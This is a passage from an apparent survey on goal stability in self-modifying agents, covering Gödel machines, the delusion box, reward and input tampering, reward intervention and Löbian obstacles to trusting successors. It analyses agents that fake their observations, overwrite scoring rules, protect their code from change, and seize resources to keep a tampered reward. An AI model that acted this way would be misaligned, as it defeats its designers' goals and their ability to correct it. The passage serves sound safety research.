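Schmidhuber is right about software, since the design lets a rewrite that passes the test replace any of it. A rewrite cannot change the hardware, which consists of the transition rule F, the clock and the input cells.

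The proofs rely in part on the reserved clock. The utility function reads the present time from it, so a program that could set the clock back would make the machine appear to have more of its life left, and so more reward to come. The machine also needs the clock to act at the time named in a target theorem.

But this hardware doesn't contain the goal. F runs a program that maximises losses as accurately as one that maximises wins. The hardware also doesn't confine the machine's successors to the original computer. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life that proves it should spend 10 years building faster hardware from the resources around it.

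Perrier's description is accurate until a rewrite replaces the agent's present axioms and utility function, because the agent uses them to judge every proposal. The successor may then have a different background or none. This is temporary stability in Koch's sense, and software can have it even if every part can be modified.

Perrier's and Koch's models also contain something that never changes. Koch writes the evolution of a system as a function F with no time index, and Perrier's U is one fixed matrix, although it may scramble the evaluator. Any model needs a law of change to determine what happens next. That law is part of the description of the system and need not be something the agent uses to judge its changes. Koch makes a similar distinction for free-energy minimisation, a principle from neuroscience. The principle may be a description of how a brain is organised, a goal the brain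 pursues, or a tool of the person modelling it, and one has to say which before asking whether a system could revise it.

### An endless loop or a decree

Perrier supports the case for a fixed part by observing that any implementation of a Gödel machine must choose between a recursive loop of evaluators, each judged by another, and an evaluator that the builder declares fixed. Perrier credits this observation to a 2012 chapter by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*.

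In 2013, Steunebrink described to Muehlhauser a closely related choice about interpreters. A tower of interpreters either goes on forever or ends in a black box. Steunebrink preferred a single interpreter, but even that one is fixed, because something has to run the code.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to evaluators, because a program needs an interpreter to run but can keep running after deleting its evaluator. A program can also change its evaluator while the interpreter stays fixed, as the take_over procedure showed.

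A Gödel machine offers a third option for evaluators, besides the loop and the permanent decree. Its current utility function judges its own replacement, with no second evaluator. The designer must still decree the first utility function and the axioms, but nothing in the design makes them permanent. The drawback is that the machine has to predict the effects of giving up its evaluator, which a system with a permanently protected evaluator doesn't have to do.

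### What each framework holds fixed

The frameworks so far differ in which part they keep fixed and how. In the table, "logical" means the part is fixed by assumption in the model or theorem. "Physical" means hardware, or software the agent cannot access, prevents changes to the part. "Temporary" means the part stays fixed only until the agent replaces it.

| Framework | The agent can read | The agent can rewrite | What stays fixed | How it is fixed |
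|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-Lisp | Environments, continuations and nearly all of the interpreter's text | Environments and continuations | The implementation beneath the tower | Physical |
| Sleight | Its code, variables and call stack | The same | The virtual machine | Physical |
| Verified just-in-time compiler | The input program and a table of translations | Branches in the code it generates | The code generator and the rules of the input language | Logical |
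| AIXI(t,l) | Its history | Nothing in its own program | The proof searcher and the rule for choosing actions | Physical |
| Gödel machine | Its memory | All its software | The transition rule, clock and input cells | Physical |
| | | | The present axioms and utility function | Temporary |
| Realistic agent | Its history | Its policy or utility function | The discount factor and the rule for forming beliefs | Logical |
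| EURISKO | Its heuristics and their records | The same | A small core of protected code | Physical |
| Success-story algorithm | Its inputs | Its policy, including how it modifies itself | The rule for undoing changes and the reward record | Physical |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | Its own code | The language model, benchmark and archive rules | Physical |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents in its archive | Agents and learned evaluators | The held-out labels | Physical |
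| | | | The learned evaluator in use | Temporary |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Earlier test results | The version in use | The scoring code, acceptance test and risk budget | Logical |

An entry marked "logical" is a condition that someone still has to meet. The Statistical Gödel Machine's theorem assumes a protected layer, so it applies to a real system only if the builder actually protects that layer. Similarly, the realistic agent's model contains no action that would alter its rule for forming beliefs, but a program on an ordinary computer might well have such an action.

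The boundary can also be less clear than a table suggests. In the success-story algorithm, the policy cannot change the rule used to evaluate it, but it helps decide when the evaluation happens. An agent that controls the timing could delay a checkpoint until after a run of good results.

Perrier classifies the Darwin Gödel Machine in two conflicting ways, as a system with a fixed benchmark and as a member of class A. The first description fits better, since the benchmark was out of the agents' reach. Koch likewise describes it as keeping its selection criteria outside the agents.

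### The cost of a fixed part

An agent cannot improve a part of itself that it cannot change. Schmidhuber raises this objection to AIXI(t,l) and to Universal Search, Leonid Levin's method of trying programs in order of a combined measure of length and running time. Universal Search's procedure is hardwired, so its enormous slowdowns stay the same however long it runs. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues make a similar case for language-model agents. They argue that components people design in advance restrict the search and may exclude the best agent. Their own system is meant to improve itself without predefined routines or a fixed optimisation algorithm.

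This is a good reason to let an agent rewrite its search procedure, but a weaker reason to let it rewrite its evaluator. A faster search is an improvement by the agent's existing standard, but a new evaluator changes that standard. Even an agent with no fixed routines needs some standard for judging whether its changes are improvements.

A fixed evaluator may be wrong, though, and the agent then cannot repair it, so the repair has to come from outside. Koch's distinction between an agent's control over its own parts and a designer's control over them leaves room for this, because a benchmark out of the agent's reach can remain within the designer's. The protection then has to keep the agent away from the evaluator without also keeping the designer away.

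## Whether stability survives when the evaluator is part of the world

A designer can prevent an agent from modifying its evaluator but still leave the evaluator's input open to manipulation. The chess-playing Gödel machine that reprogrammed the umpire's computer kept its utility function intact, but the function depended on inputs the machine could influence. An agent can therefore keep its goal through every rewrite and still defeat the goal's purpose by altering a signal that its utility function depends on.

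### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau modelled this problem with an imaginary device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The world produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

o = d(a, oᵉ),

where d is a program that the agent supplies as part of its action a. At first d passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way and differ in what they maximise.

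The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward signal that never exceeds 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Setting the box to report 1 is worth more than P per step. Leaving the box alone is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), since even in a world without a box the reward can't exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

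P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If playing chess honestly earns 0.6 per step, the threshold is about 0.71, and the agent can explore until its confidence exceeds that. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would also use the box.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only the first time its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the goal is to see a screen announcing checkmate. A real win takes 40 steps, while the box can show the screen in one. The agent will then use the box if it thinks the probability that the box will work is above 2^(1−40), or about 1 in 550 billion.

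The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it sets the box to produce a sequence simple enough to predict without error.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone, apart from trying it out. Its utility rises as it rules out possible environments, and it can't rule out any by looking at output it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this, without a full proof, for a version that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialised, whereas people want to build agents for many purposes. For example, a knowledge-seeking chess program would lose on purpose if it learned more by losing.

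### When the environment can erase the agent

These agents lose nothing by deluding themselves, because nothing can harm them. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

In the simplest case, the environment can replace the reinforcement-learning agent only with a "simpleton", a program that always takes action 0 and makes the box report a reward of 0. The intact agent makes the box report 1, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. This is also the survival agent's utility function, so if both agents know their environment, they behave identically, whether the designer meant the reward to represent chess or something else.

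This agent forges only the reward part of its observations, so it can still watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations entirely, which blinds them. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent can't protect itself without looking at the world, but it risks a prediction error each time it looks.

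Seeking survival can also make an agent timid. If the environment might delete the survival agent for one step whenever it takes action 0, the agent may eventually stop taking that action for good and so never find out whether the danger has passed.

### An offer to become a simpleton

An environment that can only read the agent's code can still get it changed by rewarding the agent for changing it. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, call their example the "Simpleton Gambit". In it, a scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but as intelligent as a stone.

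In the formal version, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent turns itself into a program that always takes action 0. Otherwise, the agent continues to receive an average reward of r̄. The reinforcement-learning agent accepts the offer once its probability that the offer is genuine exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is the same as for the delusion box because the agent compares the same two quantities.

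The agent accepts the offer knowing the consequences, because Orseau and Ring in effect give it a realistic value function. If the offer is genuine, the successor gets the maximum value under the original function, so the goal is stable even though almost nothing remains of the agent. Everitt and colleagues' stability theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the agent's predictions don't depend on how it has modified itself, which is false when the environment reads the agent's code and sets rewards based on it.

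The other agents respond differently. A goal-seeking agent accepts the operation if it comes to believe that it can't reach its goal any other way. The knowledge-seeking agent, which had no reason to use the delusion box, accepts if only a simpleton would see complex, informative observations. Orseau and Ring could not determine whether a learning prediction-seeker would accept, since it may come to predict its world well enough without the operation. The survival agent always refuses, because its utility is 0 as soon as its code changes.

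The gambit also makes a standard measure of how well an agent learns unreliable. Hutter's criterion counts the learner's mistakes by comparing it with an ideal agent that knows the environment and has the same history. If the learner becomes a simpleton at the first step, the shared history makes the ideal agent one too. The two then act alike from that point on, so the learner counts as optimal. Orseau and Ring looked for a replacement criterion and found a problem with every one they tried.

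### An agent that the world computes

In both 2011 models, something outside the world still runs the agent's code, instantly and without error. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), remove this last separation. The agent is now a region of the world's memory, and the world's own laws carry out its computations and may overwrite it at any time. The best agent is

π* = the π₁ of at most l bits that maximises V(π₁),

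V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The sum runs over all possible contents πₜ of the agent's memory at step t. The function ρ gives the probability that the world will produce those contents, γₜ is a weight that discounts the future, and u is the utility function. Earlier value functions maximize over actions at every future step. After its first line, this one only sums over what the world might do, so choosing an agent means choosing its first program.

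Suppose a designer must choose between two chess programs. Program A receives a reward of 0.9 per step, but other processes on the same computer have a 20% chance of erasing it after each step. Program B spends part of its time guarding its memory, which lowers its reward to 0.6 per step and its chance of erasure to 5%. An erased program receives no further reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, A is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.2 and B is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 4.1, so the designer should install B. This calculation treats guarding memory and playing chess as parts of one problem.

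In this model, an agent can make predictions about its own machinery, for instance that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring argue that AIXI, AIXI(t,l) and the Gödel machine, as currently defined, can't make such predictions even in principle. But their model also limits what any agent can achieve, because for every reinforcement-learning agent there is a world where that agent's code always gets a reward of 0 and every other agent gets 1. Fallenstein and Soares later used a similar model to study agents that need a proof before they rewrite themselves.

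The agent can hardly be said to have a goal of its own, because the formula contains u but the program it selects need not represent u. Orseau and Ring give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. In their example, u is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. The best first program avoids whatever would destroy the heart, but it may contain no description of the heart or of survival. By their account, only whoever writes the first program makes a genuine choice, and the programmers are themselves part of the world.

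Goal stability can still be defined in this model as how well the later contents of the agent's memory serve u. If a program stores a utility function, the world may overwrite it like any other pattern in memory. If u depends only on the agent's memory, a program that fills its memory with the right pattern scores perfectly, as with the delusion box. If u covers the whole environment, which the model allows, faking a memory gains nothing. The designer has to specify what a good world looks like and know ρ well enough to predict which first program will bring it about.

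### Two ways to tamper with a reward

A designer usually can't calculate the best first program, but may still be able to tell which parts of the world an agent would benefit from changing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do this with causal influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019; journal version 2021). In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's actions, diamonds the rewards it maximises, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another, and a dotted arrow into an action shows what the agent knows when it acts.

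Two rules make the diagrams useful:

- An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward.
- If every path from that thing to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

An arrow stands for a possible effect, so a diagram can rule out a motive but can't establish one.

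The reward at step t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the scoring rule in use. Reward function tampering changes the rule, as when the chess program overwrites its scoring routine. Input tampering corrupts the rule's information about the world without changing the rule, as when a chess robot tapes a photograph of a checkmate over the camera that watches the board. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers from its records did something similar. Everitt and colleagues distinguish both from exploiting a badly written rule, such as playing for stalemate when the rule counts stalemates as wins.

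A grid of rocks and diamonds illustrates function tampering. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, but the initial scoring rule mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the rule. The agent can also step on two tiles that reverse the rule's rewards for rocks and for diamonds. A standard reinforcement learner makes the rule reward both, then collects both. In a diagram of the problem, the designer wants the agent to use the path from the first action to the next state and on to a reward. Another path runs from the action to the next scoring rule, Θ₂, and on to the same reward.

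### Scoring the future by the present rule

The first design closes the second path by scoring all future states with the current rule, as a Gödel machine does. Every reward in the diagram then has an arrow from Θ₁ and none from Θ₂, and Θ₁ already exists when the agent first acts. An indirect path remains, because the first action can change Θ₂, which affects the second action, which affects the state that Θ₁ will score.

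An agent that takes this path into account protects its present rule, for the same reasons as any realistic agent. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its present rule will choose all its later actions, the indirect path disappears as well. The agent then neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

The second agent uses the ignorant value function, which makes it indifferent to changes to itself. It may therefore wreck itself without noticing, but it also lets the user correct it. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether it matters more that the agent protects its rule from accidents or that people can change it.

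The realistic version needs three assumptions, each of which appears in the diagram as a missing arrow:

- The scoring rule is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can see the rule and respond to it, as in the simpleton offer.
- The rule carries no information about how the world will change. If it did, the agent might alter the rule to learn something from the user's reaction.
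- The rule scores states of the world, not later scoring rules.

The ignorant version does not need the second. Neither version addresses input tampering, because both assume the rule has access to the real state Sₜ.

### Rewards the agent cannot influence

An agent that ignores future corrections does not prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that let the agent plan for corrections without benefiting from influencing them.

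In direct learning, the agent maximises reward under the rule the user really intends, Θ*, which it treats as an unknown fact. In the diagram, Θ* is a circle with no incoming arrows. Its outgoing arrows lead to every reward and to the data the user provides, such as answers to questions. The agent's actions can affect the data, but every path from the data to a reward goes through the agent's later actions. By the second rule, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about Θ*. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible.

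This depends on the agent correctly modeling how the data relate to Θ*. The agent can't learn that relation from experience, because it never observes Θ* or the true rewards, so the designer has to supply it. One proposal assumes that users pursue what they want more or less rationally. But if the agent has corrupted the data, the data no longer reflect a rational user. If the designer of the chess program assumes that every message on the console comes from the user, the program will treat a message from a stranger, or one it caused itself, as evidence of what the user wants.

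The other design scores the agent by the rule the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and waiting there. Its diagram has two copies of the world, one showing what happens and the other showing what would have happened under the harmless policy. The design computes each reward from the state in the first copy and the scoring rule in the second, which the agent's real actions can't affect. The agent doesn't need a theory of what users intend, but it has to learn how they revise the rule, and they must revise it the same way in both copies. However, the agent may ignore a genuine correction. If the user notices a flaw only because the agent has started to play recklessly, the correction doesn't count, because the user would not have noticed the flaw under the harmless policy.

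A learning process can be "unriggable" and still fail these requirements. A comment on a post by Armstrong suggests that an agent can't shift an unriggable process on average, while it can't control an uninfluenceable one in any individual case. Suppose the designer is equally likely to say "win" or "teach", and the program can replace the answer with a coin toss. Each goal still has a 50% probability, so the process is unriggable, but the program may end up with a different goal from the one the designer would have named.

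Even an agent that can't influence the answer may go to great lengths to get it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

### Rewards computed from a model of the world

To model input tampering, Everitt and colleagues use a version of the grid in which the agent sees only four tiles and can stick pictures of diamonds over parts of its camera. The scoring rule uses the same camera, so tampering also hides information the agent may need. If the rule had its own camera, the agent could cover that one and still see clearly, which would make tampering more attractive.

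A scoring rule can in principle overcome this by using the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, it could reward only an agent that moves up one tile, goes right and stays there. But a designer who can specify the correct behaviour in that much detail might as well program it directly.

Hibbard's answer is to compute utility from a model of the world that the agent learns. People already judge many things in this way. Hibbard gives the example of being confident that one's dogs, out of sight and silent, are resting in the kitchen, and of caring about the state of the dogs rather than about any observation of them. The method has two steps. First, the agent finds the model q that best explains its history h, which is the one with the highest value of

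P(h | q) · ρ(q),

where ρ(q) is the model's prior probability. It then averages utility over the hidden states z that this model considers possible:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Suppose the chess robot tapes its photograph over the camera and sees the same checkmate three times in a row. Under one model, the camera still shows the board, and each unchanging view has a probability of 0.2. Under another, the camera shows a photograph, and each view has a probability of 1. Even if the first model starts out eight times as probable, its score is now 8 × 0.2³ = 0.064, against 1 for the second, so the agent adopts the second. If the hidden board has a 5% chance of being won under that model, and a win is worth 1, the utility is 0.05, much lower than the 0.6 for honest play, even though every observation shows a checkmate. The history has to include the robot's own actions, because the memory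 of taping up the photograph helps distinguish the two models.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a closely related design, in which the scoring rule takes the agent's beliefs as its input. In their diagram, arrows run to those beliefs from the state of the world and from the agent's current predictive model, and another arrow runs from the beliefs to the reward. If the agent plans as though it will keep its current model, no path leads from its actions through a later model to a reward, so it has no reason to corrupt the model. This again assumes that the model is private and the scoring rule is fixed.

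Some misleading observations are still possible under the diagram, because beliefs depend on what the agent sees. The design works only if the beliefs track progress on the task and the scoring rule matches how they are encoded. Retraining can break that match. One model might encode "90% sure of a win" as (0.9, 0.1) and its replacement might encode it as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring rule based on the first number would then reward losing.

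Hibbard's scheme requires the designer to write a utility function about a model that doesn't exist yet. This is straightforward if the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, and impossible if the designer knows nothing about it. The physical world lies in between, so the designer has to supply specifications, such as names, descriptions and images, for the agent to match against structures in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard demonstrates the method on two small examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note by Hibbard, adds that an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler problems than self-delusion, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may get shot while trying to dry their hair.

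### Would an advanced agent intervene in its reward?

A specification can also match the wrong thing. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argue that an agent that learns its goal from data will run into this problem. They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can form two hypotheses about its goal. Reward may depend on the number on the box (the distal hypothesis) or on the number the camera sees (the proximal hypothesis). As long as the camera has a clear view of the box, every observation fits both hypotheses.

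The agent can test the two hypotheses by placing a card with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. If the reward rises to 1, the proximal hypothesis was right, and the agent now knows how to get the maximum reward. It would then have reason to use more and more resources to keep anyone from removing the card, which would put it in competition with people.

The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, weighs the benefits and downsides of testing them, and does not start with a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis. It also assumes that the test has little downside, that an agent with enough possible actions can probably carry out any intervention that no theory rules out, and that an advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents who try to stop it.

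In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against picturing trained agents as planning to get reward. In most deep reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses reward to adjust the network. This strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, but the trained network need not represent reward or pursue it. If a network never covered the camera during training, that behaviour was never strengthened. This is a strong objection to applying the conclusion to every system trained with rewards. The objection is weaker for an agent that explicitly predicts its reward and picks actions accordingly, like the kind Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe.

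The assumption about bias is also open to dispute. Hibbard's specifications amount to an attempt to supply such a bias by defining the agent's goal in advance as concerning the box and not the camera. Whether this succeeds depends on how well the specification distinguishes the box from the camera in a model the designer has never seen.

### What each design has to know

Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to protect a reward process from ever more capable agents, so they prefer designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering. Some of these designs can be combined. For example, an agent could score its beliefs by its current reward rule and plan as though neither that rule nor its predictive model will change. Under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions, such an agent would have no reason to tamper with the rule, the model or the inputs.

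Using the present rule stops the agent from gaining by changing the rule, but this alone does not remove the evaluator from the signal, because the camera still supplies the state that the rule scores. The other designs replace the signal, and each needs knowledge that the signal had made unnecessary. Direct learning scores outcomes by what the user intends, so the designer must know how people's words and behaviour depend on their intentions. The counterfactual design needs accurate predictions of how people would have revised the rule in a hypothetical world. If the design scores a model of the world, the designer must describe the goal well enough for the agent to find it in whatever model it learns. Belief-based rewards also need a rule that can interpret the agent's beliefs.

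In chess, the designer can write all this down before the first move. For an agent in the physical world, the description will probably contain mistakes, and the agent would then protect those mistakes along with the rest of its utility function.

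## Whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does

A realistic agent judges a rewrite by predicting what its successor will do, and the theorem about such agents assumes that the prediction is right. The prediction is hard to get right if the successor is more capable than the agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that an agent that could work out its successor's actions in every situation would already know what to do in all of them, so the successor would not be smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) uses the term "Vingean reflection" for reliable reasoning about more intelligent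 future versions of oneself.

A chess program about to install a deeper search cannot list the moves the new version will play, but it may still have general information about them, for instance that the new version departs from a safe default only when it has proved that another move is at least as good. If both versions use the same theory for their proofs, two theorems of logic show that the program cannot use this information as a reason to trust the new version, even though it seems like an excellent one.

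### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. A program can check proofs in T, so the claim "T proves φ" is a statement about a computation, and T can express it. Logicians write this statement as □_T φ, and they write T ⊢ φ for the fact that T proves φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that T cannot prove its own consistency, unless it is inconsistent:

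if T ⊢ ¬□_T(0 = 1), then T is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general:

if T ⊢ (□_T φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1".

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

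1. Suppose T proves □_T φ → φ. Let S be the theory T with the extra axiom "φ is false".
2. S proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. S can prove this too, so S proves that S is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, S is inconsistent.
5. The assumption that φ is false therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

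Suppose we add to a theory the harmless-sounding axiom "if there is a proof that this queen sacrifice wins, then it wins", where the proof may use the new axiom. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory then proves that the sacrifice wins, however bad the move is.

### Agents that approve their own kind

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied these theorems to self-modification. They modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, calls these "tiling" agents. The pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

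The simplest such agent acts only after proving in T that its action achieves the goal. When it considers building a successor with the same rule, it would like to reason that the successor will act only on a proof, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore achieve the goal. Löb's theorem rules out the second step, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares worked out the argument for an agent with two components. A fallback policy gives a default action for each observation. A suggester, which may be clever but which nobody fully trusts, can propose another action a, together with a proof in T of the target theorem

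EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)),

where EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observation o. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, whatever the suggester is like.

Now let the proposed action be a rewrite that produces a successor with the same design, which may have a new suggester, a new fallback policy and a theory T′. To approve the rewrite, the agent can argue as follows:

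1. T proves that the value of the rewrite is the average of EU′(o′, a′) over the possible next observations o′, where a′ is the action the successor will take after o′.
2. T proves that if the successor always took its own default action, this average would be at least as high as the value of the agent's present default.
3. From the successor's code, T proves that each a′ is either the successor's default or an action that T′ proves to be at least as good as that default.
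4. T proves that if T′ proves this inequality for an action, the inequality is true.
5. Each a′ is therefore at least as good as the successor's default. By steps 1 and 2, the rewrite is at least as good as the present default, which is the target theorem.

Suppose the chess program's default is worth 0.5. After the rewrite, it will face one of two equally likely positions, in which the new default moves are worth 0.4 and 0.6, averaging 0.5. In the first position the successor will find a better move, worth 0.7, and in the second it will play the default, so the rewrite is worth (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. The present program has no information about the better move. It has only a guarantee that any departure from the default will come with a proof, and it needs step 4 to conclude from this that the rewrite is worth at least 0.5.

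Step 4 depends on a general schema, which T must prove for every property φ:

T ⊢ ∀n: □_T′ φ(n) → φ(n).

Here n can stand for any action or observation, each coded as a number. If T and T′ are the same theory, this schema makes T inconsistent, because putting 0 = 1 in place of φ(n) makes T prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, T would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the new fallback policy the worst one available. An agent with such a theory would accept any action for which its suggester wrote out the proof.

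If both theories are ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent), the schema is missing and the argument stops at step 3. The agent then cannot use the argument to approve even a trivial rewrite. The agent's designers could use it because they believed that T was sound, but the agent cannot rely on that reason.

### The button that nobody presses

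Giving the agent more trust in its successor by other means may not solve the problem. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button, at any time. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

In the procrastination paradox, the agent considers doing nothing. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that waiting does no harm. It repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

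In the model, pressing the button is the default action and is worth 1. Doing nothing is worth whatever the successor achieves. With the schema, T proves that the successor does at least as well as its own default, which is also to press the button. The target theorem for doing nothing therefore follows, both now and at every later step. Without the schema, an agent that uses ZFC cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the paradox. A solution that lets agents approve harmless rewrites must not also let them approve endless delay.

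The informal argument involves no formal proofs and assumes only that an agent trusts its successor's reasons without checking whether they consist of the same trust in a further successor. If a press tomorrow were worth less than a press today, the agent would not be tempted to wait in this case, but the theory would still be inconsistent.

### Chains of theories

The schema causes no contradiction if T is stronger than T′. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, and later Fallenstein and Soares, describe a chain of theories that starts with T₀ = ZFC. Each Tₙ₊₁ contains Tₙ and adds the axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can approve no more successors by this method. All the theories are consistent if ZFC remains consistent when an axiom about very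 large infinite sets is added, as set theorists commonly assume.

A designer could start from T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead, but the index would still fall with each successor. It would fall even when the agent left its code unchanged, because that also counts as choosing a successor. A chess program that needs a proof about its own future behaviour before an ordinary move would use up one theory on that move.

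Fallenstein found a sequence that runs the other way. It consists of infinitely many sound theories, each of which proves that the *next* one is right about statements of a certain form:

Tₙ ⊢ ∀k: □_Tₙ₊₁ φ(k) → φ(k), where φ(k) has the form "for all ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)"

and a program can decide ψ(k, ℓ) for any given k and ℓ. "At no time ℓ has the program lost its queen" has this form if the environment is computable. Since the numbers go up, an agent can approve an unlimited series of successors.

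The restriction matters because many goals do not have this form. "The button will be pressed at some time" is a claim that a suitable ℓ exists, not that something holds for all ℓ, so the sequence does not in general justify trusting a proof of it. The procrastinating agent relied on a statement of this kind.

Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of utilities can be put into the required form if later rewards count for less. Suppose successive steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and no step's utility exceeds 1. Adding the rewrite's weighted utilities for the first few steps, then assuming a utility of 1 for every later step, gives an upper bound on its total. If the rewrite is at least as good as the default, this bound is never below any partial total for the default. Suppose the default earns 0.6 at every step and a bad rewrite earns 0.4. After three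 steps, the rewrite's upper bound is 0.4 × 7/8 + 1/8 = 0.475, while the default's partial total is 0.6 × 7/8 = 0.525, so a finite calculation shows that the rewrite is worse. The method requires utilities and weights that a program can compute exactly, and Fallenstein and Soares still describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Perhaps an agent should be nearly certain of its successor's conclusions rather than claim to have proved them. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász constructed a logic in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If the probability it assigns to a statement is strictly between two numbers, the system is certain of that, although it may be unable to state the exact value. This slight imprecision avoids the contradictions that a perfect truth predicate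 would cause.

Fallenstein later showed that the probabilistic system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based agents are. No practical agent could run the system, because its probabilities are uncomputable.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. The prices must not let any trader with a reasonably fast strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner can meet this condition without knowing all the consequences of its beliefs. Logical induction can be computed, but only very slowly.

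One consequence is a theorem on self-trust. If the reasoner supposes that its later probability for φ will be above p, then under that supposition its present probability for φ is approximately p or more. Suppose a chess program now gives White a 50% chance of winning a certain endgame. On the supposition that it will give more than 80% after another day of analysis, it already gives about 80% or more, without knowing what the analysis will find. This resembles the schema "if the successor proves it, it is true", with a high probability in place of proof. The theorem blurs the threshold p slightly because a sharp one could cause trouble with statements such as "my later probability for this statement will be below p".

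The theorem holds in the limit, as the reasoner thinks for longer and longer, so it guarantees nothing definite about any particular day. It also applies to beliefs, not choices. A program may trust its later estimate of an endgame and still have reason to rewrite the rule it will later use to choose moves.

### Is the Gödel machine blocked?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that both of their difficulties apply to the Gödel machine. They describe it as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain such an agent. It cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so when it considers rewriting itself into another Gödel machine with the same theory, it cannot rely on what the new machine will prove.

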